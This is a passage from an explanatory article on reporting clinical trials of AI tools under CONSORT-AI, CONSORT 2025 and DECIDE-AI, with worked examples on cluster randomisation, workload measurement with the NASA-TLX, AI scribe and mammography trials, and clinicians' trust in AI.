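| 19 | Any analysis of performance errors, or the reason for not doing one | 27 |
| 25 | Whether and how others can get access to the system or its code | 4 |

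### The items on clinicians

Six of the 14 items concern the clinicians. Under item 2a (i), authors state who should use the system and what part it plays in the decision. Liu and colleagues note that the same system might replace part of a clinician's judgement, add to it, or settle a disagreement. An entry for the scan tool could be "The tool advises emergency physicians after the first examination; the physician decides."

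The explanation of item 4b deals almost entirely with technology, although the item sounds as if it covers clinical workflow. It lists special hardware, cloud connections and any retraining of the model on local data. Authors can comply without mentioning where the advice appears or what the physician has to stop doing to read it, though one more sentence would cover both.

Item 5 (iv) concerns people who prepare or choose what goes into the system. For example, an endoscopist might select a video clip for the software to examine. If the result is wrong, readers need to know whether the clip or the software was at fault. For the scan tool, a good entry defines the tenderness grades, describes the physicians' training and gives the number of patients with no grade.

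Under item 5 (v), authors describe the output, which might be a diagnosis, a probability, a recommended action, an alarm or an automatic change to a drug infusion. A recommendation to scan or not to scan is easy to specify, but for a chatbot, authors can specify only the form of the output and then provide the conversations.

Item 5 (vi), on how the output contributed to decisions, is the closest to the subject of a human-AI team study. According to its explanation, authors should describe how users should interpret and act on the output, any thresholds for action, the expertise users need, and their training. They should describe the control arm's information in the same way. If the invented control physicians had a printed scanning rule on the wall, the trial would compare the tool with that rule, not with unaided judgement.

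Liu and colleagues also want authors to report any difference between how people made decisions and the procedure intended in the protocol. This request appears only in the explanation, so authors who work from the one-page checklist will miss it. Authors can report a difference only if the protocol set out the intended procedure, as it should under SPIRIT-AI item 11a (vi). Suppose the invented protocol required physicians to record a provisional decision, open the advice and then decide. The report might continue: "Physicians followed this order for 720 of 1,000 patients. They opened the advice first for 130 and never opened it for 150." Without those sentences, readers would assume that physicians had formed their own opinion about all 1,000 patients before weighing the advice.

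Item 19 asks investigators to report how they looked for performance errors and what they found, or explain why they didn't look. Investigators decide what counts as an error, from a small loss of accuracy to a failure to produce any output. In the invented trial, two physicians who had not treated the patients might review every record after 30 days. They might find that the tool had advised against a scan for 10 of the 100 patients who needed one, and had advised a scan for 315 of the 900 who didn't. Reporting this would satisfy the item. What the treating physicians did with the wrong advice matters just as much to patients, but the item's explanation doesn't cover it. If they had scanned five of the ten patients the tool missed, only five patients would have gone without a scan they needed.

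### What CONSORT-AI leaves out

CONSORT-AI adds nothing to the CONSORT items on outcomes, sample size, statistical methods or baseline data. A trial of the scan tool could comply with it while reporting only the number of scans. The authors would not have to report whether physicians' decisions were more accurate, how long the decisions took, or how often physicians followed the advice. They also would not have to describe the physicians beyond the expertise needed to use the tool.

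Liu and colleagues concentrated on describing the intervention, partly because journal editors told them that manuscripts often lacked these details. They also had few finished trials to learn from. Leaving out a list of outcomes is defensible because CONSORT covers every kind of trial, and no single list would suit both a colonoscopy aid and a chatbot for depression. Leaving out baseline data on clinicians is harder to defend, since their skill affects the result of almost any trial in which they use AI. Liu and colleagues describe their items as a minimum, so trial authors can add a table describing the clinicians.

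### What CONSORT 2025 changed

The new general checklist supplies part of what is missing. In the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) set out 30 items, some adapted from earlier guidelines on surgery, physiotherapy and other treatments whose results depend on the person giving them. They tell authors to stop using the 2010 version.

The new item 12b covers eligibility criteria for trial sites and for the people who deliver the intervention. An expanded checklist in the supplement to the *CONSORT 2025 statement* gives professional qualifications, years in practice, skills and training as examples. The SPIRIT checklist for protocols has had such an item since 2013, so for twelve years the guidelines covered these criteria in trial protocols but not in trial reports. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of surgical trials in which only 41% of papers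 gave eligibility criteria for the care providers and only 32% gave the number who performed the operation.

Item 24a is also new and covers how the intervention was delivered in practice. Authors report how many people delivered it, their expertise, and whether they delivered it as intended. In the scan trial, the 720, 130 and 150 patients belong here. Item 24b covers other care that patients received during the trial. If one department opened a second scanner halfway through, authors would report it here.

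These items apply to AI trials only if authors regard the physician as delivering the intervention. Item 12b begins "If applicable", so an author might argue that it doesn't apply because the software delivers the advice and the physician merely receives it. That reading would defeat the item's purpose, because the scan tool affects a patient only through what the physician does. The physician's experience therefore belongs in the paper as much as a surgeon's would.

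Item 25 is still a table of participants' characteristics. If the paper treats only patients as participants, the checklist does not require a comparison of the physicians in the two arms, who may differ by chance with only 40 physicians per arm. Suppose physicians with the tool ordered scans for 34% of their patients and physicians without it for 40%. If the same two groups had ordered scans for 36% and 40% of patients in the year before the trial, two thirds of the gap existed before the trial began. A table of the physicians' grade, years of experience and previous scan rates in each arm would let readers check for such differences.

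### Two sets of numbers

Nobody seems to have updated CONSORT-AI to match CONSORT 2025. In August 2026, the EQUATOR Network's register, *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials*, had entries for other interventions, such as acupuncture, but none for AI, though a team could be working without having registered. Hopewell and colleagues say they will work with the leaders of CONSORT extensions to bring them into line with the new version, and they advise authors to use the existing extensions until then. They don't list CONSORT-AI among their examples, but the advice plainly covers it.

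Authors therefore have to work with two numbering systems in which some numbers now have two meanings. Item 19 covers performance errors in CONSORT-AI, but in CONSORT 2025 it covers whether the staff who enrolled patients could see the random allocation sequence, so a reviewer who writes "item 19 is missing" could mean either. Item 25 covers access to the code in CONSORT-AI and baseline data in CONSORT 2025. Item 5 has changed from the intervention to funding and conflicts of interest.

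The simplest solution is to complete the CONSORT 2025 checklist for the trial, attach the 14 AI items as a second list, and give their labels in full, as in "CONSORT-AI 19". Most of the table above comes from the supplement to the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, which matches each 2010 item with its successor. It matches the old item 25 with the new item on funding, because the general item covered funding. The AI addition to item 25 covers access to the AI system, which fits better under the new item 4, on sharing data, code and other materials. The departures from protocol in 5 (vi) fit under 24a, because they describe what happened in practice.

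Another team has already made this kind of translation, for *Reporting of dog-assisted intervention trials*. They drafted their items on the 2010 version of CONSORT, matched them to the 2025 version when it appeared, and found that none needed rewording. The 2025 update might not require rewording CONSORT-AI either, though there may be other reasons to do so. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, argue that CONSORT-AI's items on input data suit scans and laboratory results better than text that users type during the trial. They also note that no item covers the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers. Only 20 of the 74 reports they examined included the system prompt.

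### When investigators randomise clinicians

CONSORT-AI has no item on whom investigators randomise, although the choice affects both bias and precision. If they randomise patients, each physician treats some patients with the tool and some without. Physicians who learn from the tool that a certain kind of patient rarely needs a scan may also order fewer scans for control patients, which shrinks the difference between the arms. If physicians come to depend on the tool and do worse without it, as the Polish endoscopists may have done, the difference grows.

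Randomising physicians avoids both problems but yields less information from the same number of patients. Patients of the same physician tend to have similar results, since some physicians order scans readily and others don't. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one patient's outcome and $\rho$ the correlation between the outcomes of two patients who see the same physician. The total for $m$ patients then has variance $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$, where the second term comes from the pairs of patients. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of one physician's average, and dividing again by $k$ gives the variance for an arm with $k$ physicians:

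$$\frac{\sigma^2}{km}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

The part before the brackets is the variance that $km$ independent patients would give. The part in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases that variance. In the invented trial, $m$ is 25 and $\rho$ is 0.05, so the design effect is 2.2 and each arm gives the same precision as about 455 independent patients.

This can change the trial's conclusion. With scan rates of 34% and 40%, an analysis that treated all 2,000 patients as independent would give a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of 1.8 to 10.2 percentage points, which excludes zero. Allowing for the design effect, the interval is about −0.3 to 12.3, which includes zero, so the trial does not establish that the tool reduced scanning. Authors can allow for clustering by including the physician in the statistical model or by comparing the 40 physicians'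 scan rates in one arm with the 40 in the other.

Recruiting more physicians helps more than recruiting more patients for each one. If the 40 invented physicians in each arm saw 50 patients each, the 2,000 patients per arm would count as about 580 independent patients. With 80 physicians per arm seeing 25 patients each, the same 2,000 would count as about 909. With 40 physicians per arm, the total could never count as more than 800, however many patients they saw.

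The result is sensitive to $\rho$, which investigators have to guess before the trial. At 0.01 each arm would be equivalent to about 806 independent patients, and at 0.10 about 294. Authors should therefore report both the value they assumed, with the other sample-size assumptions under item 16a, and the value they observed. Even a small correlation matters when each clinician sees many patients. The 103 clinical officers in the Kenyan trial saw about 94 patients each, so a $\rho$ of 0.01 would nearly halve the information from its 9,691 patients. The design effect also rises if a few busy physicians see most of the patients. Authors can show this by reporting the number of patients per physician, which the expanded CONSORT 2025 checklist includes under item 22a.

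Randomising physicians can also introduce bias. Physicians know whether they have the tool before patients arrive, so if they also choose which patients to enrol, those with the tool might pick the doubtful cases where they want advice. The two arms would then contain different kinds of patients, even though the physicians were assigned at random. Investigators can prevent this by automatically including every eligible patient from the hospital's records, and should report doing so. CONSORT's extension for cluster trials covers these matters more fully.

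### The GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues, and its successors

Goh and colleagues randomised physicians in this way in a trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2024, but used written cases instead of patients. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The design is still a useful example because many later trials resemble it.

The investigators recruited 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine, 26 fully qualified and 24 still in training. Half could use GPT-4 through the ChatGPT website along with their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which arm they came from, and a physician could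 earn credit for sound reasoning without naming the right diagnosis.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval includes a gain of 8 points, so the trial does not prove that GPT-4 made no difference. The statistical model had to account for differences between physicians and between cases because each physician contributed several scores. Physicians took a median of 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

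The investigators wrote the prompt for GPT-4 alone with some care, whereas the physicians using GPT-4 wrote their own prompts without training. The model may therefore have given the physicians worse answers than it gave the investigators. Much of the later discussion nevertheless treated the 16-point lead of GPT-4 alone over the physicians with usual sources as evidence that physicians ignore good advice. That lead is also imprecise, with an interval from 2 to 30, because it rests on only six cases.

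To choose between these explanations, a reader needs to know the physicians' training, what they typed, what GPT-4 answered and whether they adopted its answer. This information belongs under items 5 (iv) and 5 (vi). The ordinary baseline table described the physicians because they were the participants. If the same 50 physicians had treated real patients, and only the patients had been counted as participants, the table could have left the physicians out.

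The trials that followed changed one or more features of the design. Goh and colleagues' second trial kept GPT-4 but moved from diagnosis to decisions about treatment and care. Everett and colleagues varied whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the physician, and the nephrology trial used GPT-5 and scored only the top three diagnoses. All three found a benefit, but the tasks, scoring and physicians' training differed as well as the models, so comparing the trials can't isolate the effect of the model. Researchers who want their trial to be comparable with an earlier one could reuse its cases and scoring, or at least state which of these features they changed.

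### How well published trials follow CONSORT-AI

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 trials published in the two years after CONSORT-AI. The median trial met 90% of the items in CONSORT 2010 and CONSORT-AI combined, and 86% of the AI items alone. Ko and colleagues examined 74 reports of trials of generative AI published up to April 2026 and found much lower reporting rates for most of the items on clinicians.

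| CONSORT-AI item | Martindale and colleagues, 65 trials | Ko and colleagues, 74 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2a (i), intended use and users | 98% | 80% |
| 4b, fit with the trial site | 98% | 28% |
| 5 (iv), people handling input data | 97% | 34% |
| 5 (v), output | 100% | 95% |
| 5 (vi), contribution to decisions | 100% | 51% |
| 19, performance errors | 77% | 36% |

Reporting did not necessarily get worse between the two audits, because they scored reports differently and covered different kinds of trials. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it didn't apply to the trial, while Ko and colleagues left such cases out. Ko and colleagues also split each item into separate questions and gave credit only if the report answered all that applied. On item 5 (iv), the average report answered 69% of the questions, but only 34% of reports answered every one. The largest group of trials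 in the earlier audit tested software that marks suspicious areas during endoscopy. In the later audit, all but one trial tested language models, more often for patients and the public than for clinicians.

That difference in users matters for item 5 (vi). All 23 reports in which clinicians used the AI met it, against six of the 38 in which patients or the public did. But it seems unlikely that all 23 trials had compared physicians' decisions with the protocol. A paper that mentioned no departures presumably met the item, whether the investigators had found none or had never checked. The perfect score for clinician-facing trials therefore shows that authors described the procedure, but not that physicians followed it.

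Two items that matter to clinicians, 5 (iv) and 19, are poorly reported. Six of the 14 trials of clinical decision support in the later audit fully reported item 5 (iv), which covers how users handle the input and what expertise they need. Fewer than four in ten of all the reports fully covered item 19, on performance errors, and papers that cited CONSORT-AI did no better. Martindale and colleagues found item 19 hard to judge for some kinds of AI, such as software that delivers therapy, where an error may be only a subtly unhelpful reply. A trial like that of the scan tool should still report errors, because a panel can decide whether each patient needed a scan.

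Smaller audits fall between these two. Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, reviewed 19 published trials, and Ko and colleagues give their overall result as 65% of applicable items adequately reported. Protocols may report the clinician's part better. *Concordance with SPIRIT-AI guidelines in reporting of randomized controlled trial protocols*, a 2025 review of 12 cancer trial protocols, found that 11 covered people's handling of the input data and all 12 specified the output, but four did not state the algorithm version. With only 12 protocols, each one changes a percentage by about eight points.

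Few journals ask for CONSORT-AI. The 65 trials in the earlier audit came from 52 journals. In May 2023, two of those journals required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it, while 28 required the general CONSORT checklist. Ten of the 65 trials reported using CONSORT-AI, as did nine of the 74 reports in the later audit.

In the later audit, papers that cited the checklist met 64% of the applicable AI items, compared with 47% for the others, and the differences were clearest in item 5 (iv) and in access to the system. This may be because careful authors are more likely to use a checklist. For CONSORT itself, Hopewell and colleagues cite a review covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of 27 items, but they also say this can't prove the endorsement was the cause. Still, a journal that already requires the general checklist could require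 the 14 AI items with little extra work, and reviewers can ask for them even where the journal doesn't.

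## Measuring and reporting workload

Investigators can follow CONSORT-AI in full and still write that a tool "reduced workload" without defining the word. In some papers, workload refers to the number of tasks, such as scans to read, and in others to the time the tasks take or how much effort clinicians feel they put in. A tool can reduce one of these while increasing another.

Suppose the physicians in the invented trial ordered scans for 340 of every 1,000 patients with the tool and 400 without it. Radiologists would have 15% fewer scans to read and would save 10 hours at ten minutes per scan. But the physicians opened the advice for 850 of the 1,000 patients. If weighing it took 40 seconds each time, they spent 9.4 hours on it, so the hospital saved about half an hour of staff time. The physicians might still find their shifts easier because they had help with doubtful cases, or harder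 because they had more to check.

### What the guidelines cover

No item in the CONSORT-AI or DECIDE-AI checklist names workload. Vasey and colleagues mention it only in their explanation of DECIDE-AI item 14a, on usability, so researchers who use the checklist alone won't see it. They can still report a workload questionnaire under item 7, on human factors methods, and any tasks that moved from one person to another under item 10b.

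Otherwise, authors have only the general rule to define their outcomes, and the guidelines differ in how much detail they require. DECIDE-AI's item IV covers the primary and secondary outcomes without specifying what a definition should contain. CONSORT 2025 requires authors to give the variable, how they analysed and summarised it, and the time point. "Workload (questionnaire)" might pass under DECIDE-AI but not under CONSORT 2025. "Mean minutes per patient that physicians spent in the record during the last four weeks" would pass under both.

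### The NASA Task Load Index

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA researchers published in 1988. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that gave clinicians a validated workload or burnout questionnaire. Sixteen used the NASA-TLX or a version of it.

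In the full procedure, a person finishes a task and rates it on six scales, usually from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The person then sees the scales in all 15 possible pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it, so each weight is between 0 and 5 and the six add up to 15. The table gives the answers of one physician in the invented trial.

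| Scale | What the physician rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking the task took | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace was | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | How well it went, from perfect (0) to failure (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard the physician had to work | 60 | 3 | 180 |
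| Frustration | How irritated or stressed the physician felt | 30 | 1 | 30 |

With $r_i$ for the ratings and $w_i$ for the weights, the weighted score is

$$\frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i = \frac{880}{15} \approx 58.7$$

Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings. For this physician, the "raw" score is 270/6, or 45. The weighted score is higher because the physician gave the most weight to the scales they rated highest.

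Shorter versions of the NASA-TLX give different scores from the same answers. The four-item physician task load sums mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand and effort, which here gives 200 out of 400. Averaging only mental demand, temporal demand and effort gives 63.3. If one hospital reported 45 from the full form and another reported 63.3 from the three-item version, a reader might conclude that the second hospital's physicians were working much harder, even though only the form differed.

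The performance scale also causes errors because a high rating means poor performance. If the physician assumed that 100 meant perfect and marked 60 instead of 40, the raw score would rise from 45 to 48.3. Authors can help by printing the questions as users saw them.

Seven of the 16 published studies used all six scales, four used the three-item version and two the four-item one. One paper in the review doesn't include this information. One small simulation reported scores of 461.3 without AI and 25.0 with it. The scale ends at 100, so these figures are presumably totals of six scales. Gong and colleagues summarise the evidence on AI note-taking as reductions of 24 to 40 points. The upper figure seems to come from a trial that used the four-item version, in which 40 points out of 400 is equivalent to 10 out of 100.

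Timing also affects workload ratings. A physician who fills in the form right after seeing a patient rates the work of caring for that patient, while one who fills it in at the end of the month rates many shifts from memory, including any with computer outages. The studies in the review ranged from single sessions to six months of follow-up. A good report states when users answered and which task or period they were rating.

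Burnout questionnaires measure exhaustion from work as a whole, which a tool might not affect even if it made one task easier. Papers that use one should call the result burnout or exhaustion, not workload.

### What a 44% cut counted in Swedish mammography screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial randomised about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read every woman's mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas.

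In 2023, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues published an interim report on the first 80,033 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. It defined workload as the total number of screen readings, including those at consensus meetings, where radiologists discuss difficult cases. The AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the control group's 83,231. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, and the false-positive rate was the same in both.

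The definition is clear and the count is easy to check, but the protocol largely fixed the result in advance. In the AI group, 92% of mammograms scored below 10, so they had one reading instead of two, which by itself removes 46% of the initial readings. Counting consensus meetings, whose number hardly changed, the total fell by about 44%. If the investigators had sent the riskiest 20% to two radiologists instead of about 8%, the total would have fallen by closer to 40%, however the radiologists worked.

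Lång and colleagues write that they did not measure the time saved but estimated it by assuming that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, which gives about 740 hours, or 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. Using Norwegian data, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, found a mean of 41 seconds per reading, which would reduce the Swedish saving to about 420 hours. Neither figure allows for any effect of AI on the time per reading. Radiologists in the AI group first read the higher-risk mammograms without the software's marks and then looked again with them, which could have slowed them down, but they may have been quicker with mammograms scored as low risk.

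The trial's outcomes did not include the radiologists' own ratings of effort. Lång and colleagues worried that reading alone might make radiologists anxious and lead them to refer more cases to consensus meetings. They found no increase in referrals, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show how the work felt to the radiologists.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results. The main outcome, the rate of cancers that women discover between screening rounds, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's criterion for being no worse. The abstract also reports that AI reduced "screen reading workload", but gives no figure or definition. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, puts the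 cut in radiologists' "reading workload" at 44%. A hospital manager could easily take that to mean 44% less reading time, or even 44% less work for radiologists.

The Norwegian study shows how wrong the second interpretation would be. Hovda and colleagues estimated what would happen if AI replaced one of the two readers for every mammogram in the national programme. Even at a generous estimate of one minute per reading, screen reading took up only 9% of the working time of radiologists at the country's 16 breast centres, because they also examine women with symptoms and investigate suspicious findings. Halving the readings would therefore save 4.5% of their time, or about 3.3 full-time positions.

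More recalls could cancel that saving. Radiologists spend about an hour on each woman they call back for further tests. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, this work would grow from 6.2 to 10.8 full-time positions, and the increase would be larger than AI's saving. In the Swedish interim results, the recall rate rose only from 2.0% to 2.2%. The 44 extra recalls would take about 44 hours at the Norwegian figure of an hour each, so most of the saving would remain.

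### Time and effort in trials of AI scribes

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the visit note, which the doctor edits and signs. Scribes don't advise on diagnosis, but their trials are a useful example of how to measure workload because several measured both the time clinicians spent and the effort they reported. Two randomised trials of scribes appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

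The trial in Los Angeles, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomised 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or usual care for two months. The main outcome was the change in time spent writing notes, and the four-item task load was secondary. The table gives the differences from usual care, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Product | Time in notes | Reported task load (0 to 400) |
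|---|---|---|
| DAX Copilot | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) |
| Nabla | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |

Physicians with DAX reported less effort but didn't clearly spend less time. Physicians with Nabla spent less time, but the interval for their reported effort just includes zero. The intervals for the two products overlap too much to conclude that one saves effort and the other saves time. Both probably made the work feel somewhat easier, by about 8 to 10 points out of 100, and any time saved was probably small. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the averages also include many visits without one.

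The review by Gong and colleagues lists the trial's primary outcomes as task load and exhaustion, but the trial's abstract gives time in notes as the primary one. Someone who read only the review would think both products had succeeded on the main outcome, when only Nabla had.

In the other trial, at the Wisconsin hospital system UW Health, the team randomised 66 clinicians to start using a scribe in one of three waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison group (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). The main outcomes were professional fulfilment and a burnout score that combined exhaustion with disengagement. Task load and time in the record were secondary outcomes. The burnout score fell by 0.44 on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), but Consultant360, a medical news outlet, reports that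 fulfilment did not rise significantly.

The results on time depended partly on a few extreme values, which arose when the team rescaled the record system's figures to an eight-hour day. With the top 0.5% of observations removed, time in notes still fell by 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes. With the top 3% removed, work outside working hours fell by about 11 minutes, and the reduction was no longer statistically significant. Afshar and Baumann report these reanalyses, which show why authors should set a rule for outliers before they see the data. The Norwegian team excluded readings longer than ten minutes, assuming that the radiologist had been interrupted. This removed 0.6% of readings and cut the mean from 48 to 41 seconds, while the median stayed at 25 seconds.

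Clinicians' estimates of their time are a poor substitute for logs. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) covers 310 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco who had chosen to use a scribe. Of those who answered a survey, 86.5% thought it had reduced their documentation time, and the logs showed an average drop from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour. But physicians who reported larger savings did not, overall, have larger drops in logged time. A physician whose logged time hadn't changed still had a predicted 31% chance of reporting a significant decrease. Perhaps physicians judge time partly by effort, so a note that takes less concentration seems to take fewer minutes.

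*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in one medical group, found a similar mismatch. The logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day, while most users reported saving hours each week on work outside clinic. The survey covered all participants, but the logs covered only the 45 of 79 who used the scribe most, so the two results come from different groups as well as different measures.

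Time can also increase without a matching rise in effort. Gong and colleagues describe a German study in which software for reading prostate scans raised reading time from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes without a significant change in the NASA score. In another study in their review, clinicians' scores rose from 43 to 57 after an AI system began sending alerts about sepsis in children.

### Time that moves to another task

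A tool that speeds up one task may slow down another. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians with a scribe spent 72.6 seconds less per patient on documentation during their shifts, but 9.1 seconds more after the shift. Their total time in the record fell by 56.6 seconds, so reporting only the first figure would overstate the saving.

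In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a primary care simulation, the scribe cut documentation time by 69.1%, but visits were not significantly shorter. This was partly because clinicians had to review and edit the AI's note. Such checking is easy to leave out when measuring workload because the task didn't exist before the tool was introduced.

A larger percentage reduction can mean fewer minutes saved. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, users spent 15.9% less time in notes (1.8 minutes per appointment) and 8.5% less time in the record overall (2.4 minutes) than a control group. Appointments were no shorter and clinicians did no less documentation after hours, so it isn't clear how they used the time saved. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* also leaves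 it to further studies to find out whether clinicians spend more time on other activities.

### Missing answers and users who know their group

Clinicians who dislike a tool may not answer a survey about it. Suppose that in the invented trial 30 of the 40 physicians with the tool return the questionnaire, with an average raw score of 45, and all 40 in the control arm do, with an average of 50. The tool seems to reduce reported effort by 5 points. But if the ten who didn't answer would have averaged 65, the true average with the tool is also 50, and the tool made no difference.

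Survey response rates vary widely. Clinicians in the Wisconsin trial completed 99.7% of their surveys, and 81.3% of physicians in San Francisco answered. The largest study in Gong and colleagues' review had a response rate of 62%, and another had record-system data for 92% of clinicians but survey answers from only 57%. Because record-system logs cover nearly everyone, authors can use them to check whether respondents used the tool more than nonrespondents.

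Even a complete survey can mislead if clinicians know which group they are in and expect the tool to help. ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, a registry entry for a later analysis of the Los Angeles trial, records that the trial used no masking. Masking is hardly possible with a scribe, since physicians can see whether software has written their note. Gong and colleagues raised this concern about the Wisconsin trial's questionnaires but rated the Los Angeles trial as low risk on measurement, partly because its questionnaires were validated. Validation shows that a questionnaire measures what it should under ordinary conditions, but it doesn't prevent clinicians' expectations from affecting their answers.

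Randomisation doesn't remove the effect of clinicians' expectations on the workload they report. In UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, Joel Gordon, the system's chief medical information officer, says that a randomised trial provides "indisputable data". That description is too strong for the questionnaire results, because the clinicians had volunteered to use the AI scribe and knew whether they had it yet. Expectations affect logged time less, although clinicians may work faster when they know that investigators are watching.

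Comparing two tools reduces the problem, since everyone expects some help. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossover trial of two scribes with 160 volunteers. But such a trial can't show how either scribe compares with no scribe.

### What to report

A paper that makes a claim about workload should give readers the following:

- Whether the claim concerns a number of tasks, time or reported effort. The abstract should use the specific term, such as "44% fewer screen readings".
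- Whose work the investigators measured, and which other staff or tasks might have taken on more, including checking the AI's output and working after hours.
- For a count, what qualifies as one task and how much of the change follows directly from the protocol.
- For time, where the measurement starts and stops, the rule for extreme values, and the change in minutes as well as the percentage.
- For reported effort, the questionnaire and version, the scales, the range, which end is worse, whether the score is weighted, and when users answered.
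- How many clinicians in each arm received the questionnaire, how many answered, and whether those who answered used the tool more.
- Whether clinicians knew their group, and whether they had volunteered to use the tool.
- The share of patients for whom clinicians used the tool.
- Which measure was the primary outcome, and the results for every other measure of workload, including any that point the other way.

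## Measuring and reporting trust and reliance

Trust is a clinician's willingness to depend on a system. The experts who developed DECIDE-AI expected it to change as clinicians use a tool and find out how often it is right. They also thought that trust, deserved or not, would affect how much the tool's advice changes decisions. Knowing how trust develops would help investigators plan training and decide when a trial should start collecting data. Vasey and colleagues nevertheless left trust out of the 2022 checklist because there was no commonly accepted way to measure it in clinical AI. They attributed the omission to a need for more research, not a lack of interest, and said a later version might include an item on trust.

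### Is there an accepted measure now?

Researchers now measure trust fairly often, but in different ways. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, 57 of which explicitly measured trust. Of these, 41 used self-report, such as survey questions, and 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods. Seventeen observed behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI, and six checked whether trust matched the system's accuracy. Some studies used more than one method.

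Following a tool's advice is better described as reliance than as trust, because people can follow advice they don't trust. A physician who distrusts the hypothetical scan tool might still accept its advice because overriding it means filling in a form. Another might trust the tool but reject its advice because the patient had a scan yesterday.

Even the self-report studies don't all measure the same attitude. Strong and colleagues count questions about trust, confidence and willingness to use the system. Of the 20 studies of clinicians' attitudes in the review by Jackson and colleagues, 11 measured trust, eight measured confidence in the AI or in the decisions made with it, and seven measured how useful or good clinicians thought the AI was. A physician could find the scan tool useful as a reminder without trusting it to be right.

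Validated questionnaires do exist. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the Trust in Automation Scale, a commonly used 12-question survey, on a range of AI applications. They found it valid and reliable but often too long for studies that need frequent ratings, and also validated a short form. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, developed a questionnaire for health advice, but designed it for the public rather than clinicians.

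Studies of clinicians continue to use different questions to measure trust. *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, a survey of nurses, used an eight-item scale with statements such as "I would rely on AI without hesitation." *Factors Associated With Professionals' Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening*, a study of autism assessment, adapted items from earlier work and tested them for clarity on two professionals. *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* attributes the lack of a universally accepted scale to the many dimensions of trust and the variety of settings in which people use AI.

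So the reason Vasey and colleagues gave still holds, though less strongly than in 2022. Investigators can now choose a validated scale, but the field hasn't agreed on one, and readers can't compare a score of 5 in one paper with a score of 5 in another. Investigators can at least explain their own scores clearly. The nurse survey gives the range of its scale as 5 to 40, but the lowest possible total for eight items scored from 1 to 5 is 8.

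### What a trust score can show

A trust score depends on the task. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, 75% somewhat or strongly trusted AI for stable ward patients, but 44% did for emergency patients whose problem was still unknown. If investigators asked the invented emergency physicians whether they trusted "AI", some might think of software that flags routine test results and others of the scan tool, so the question should name the tool and the decision.

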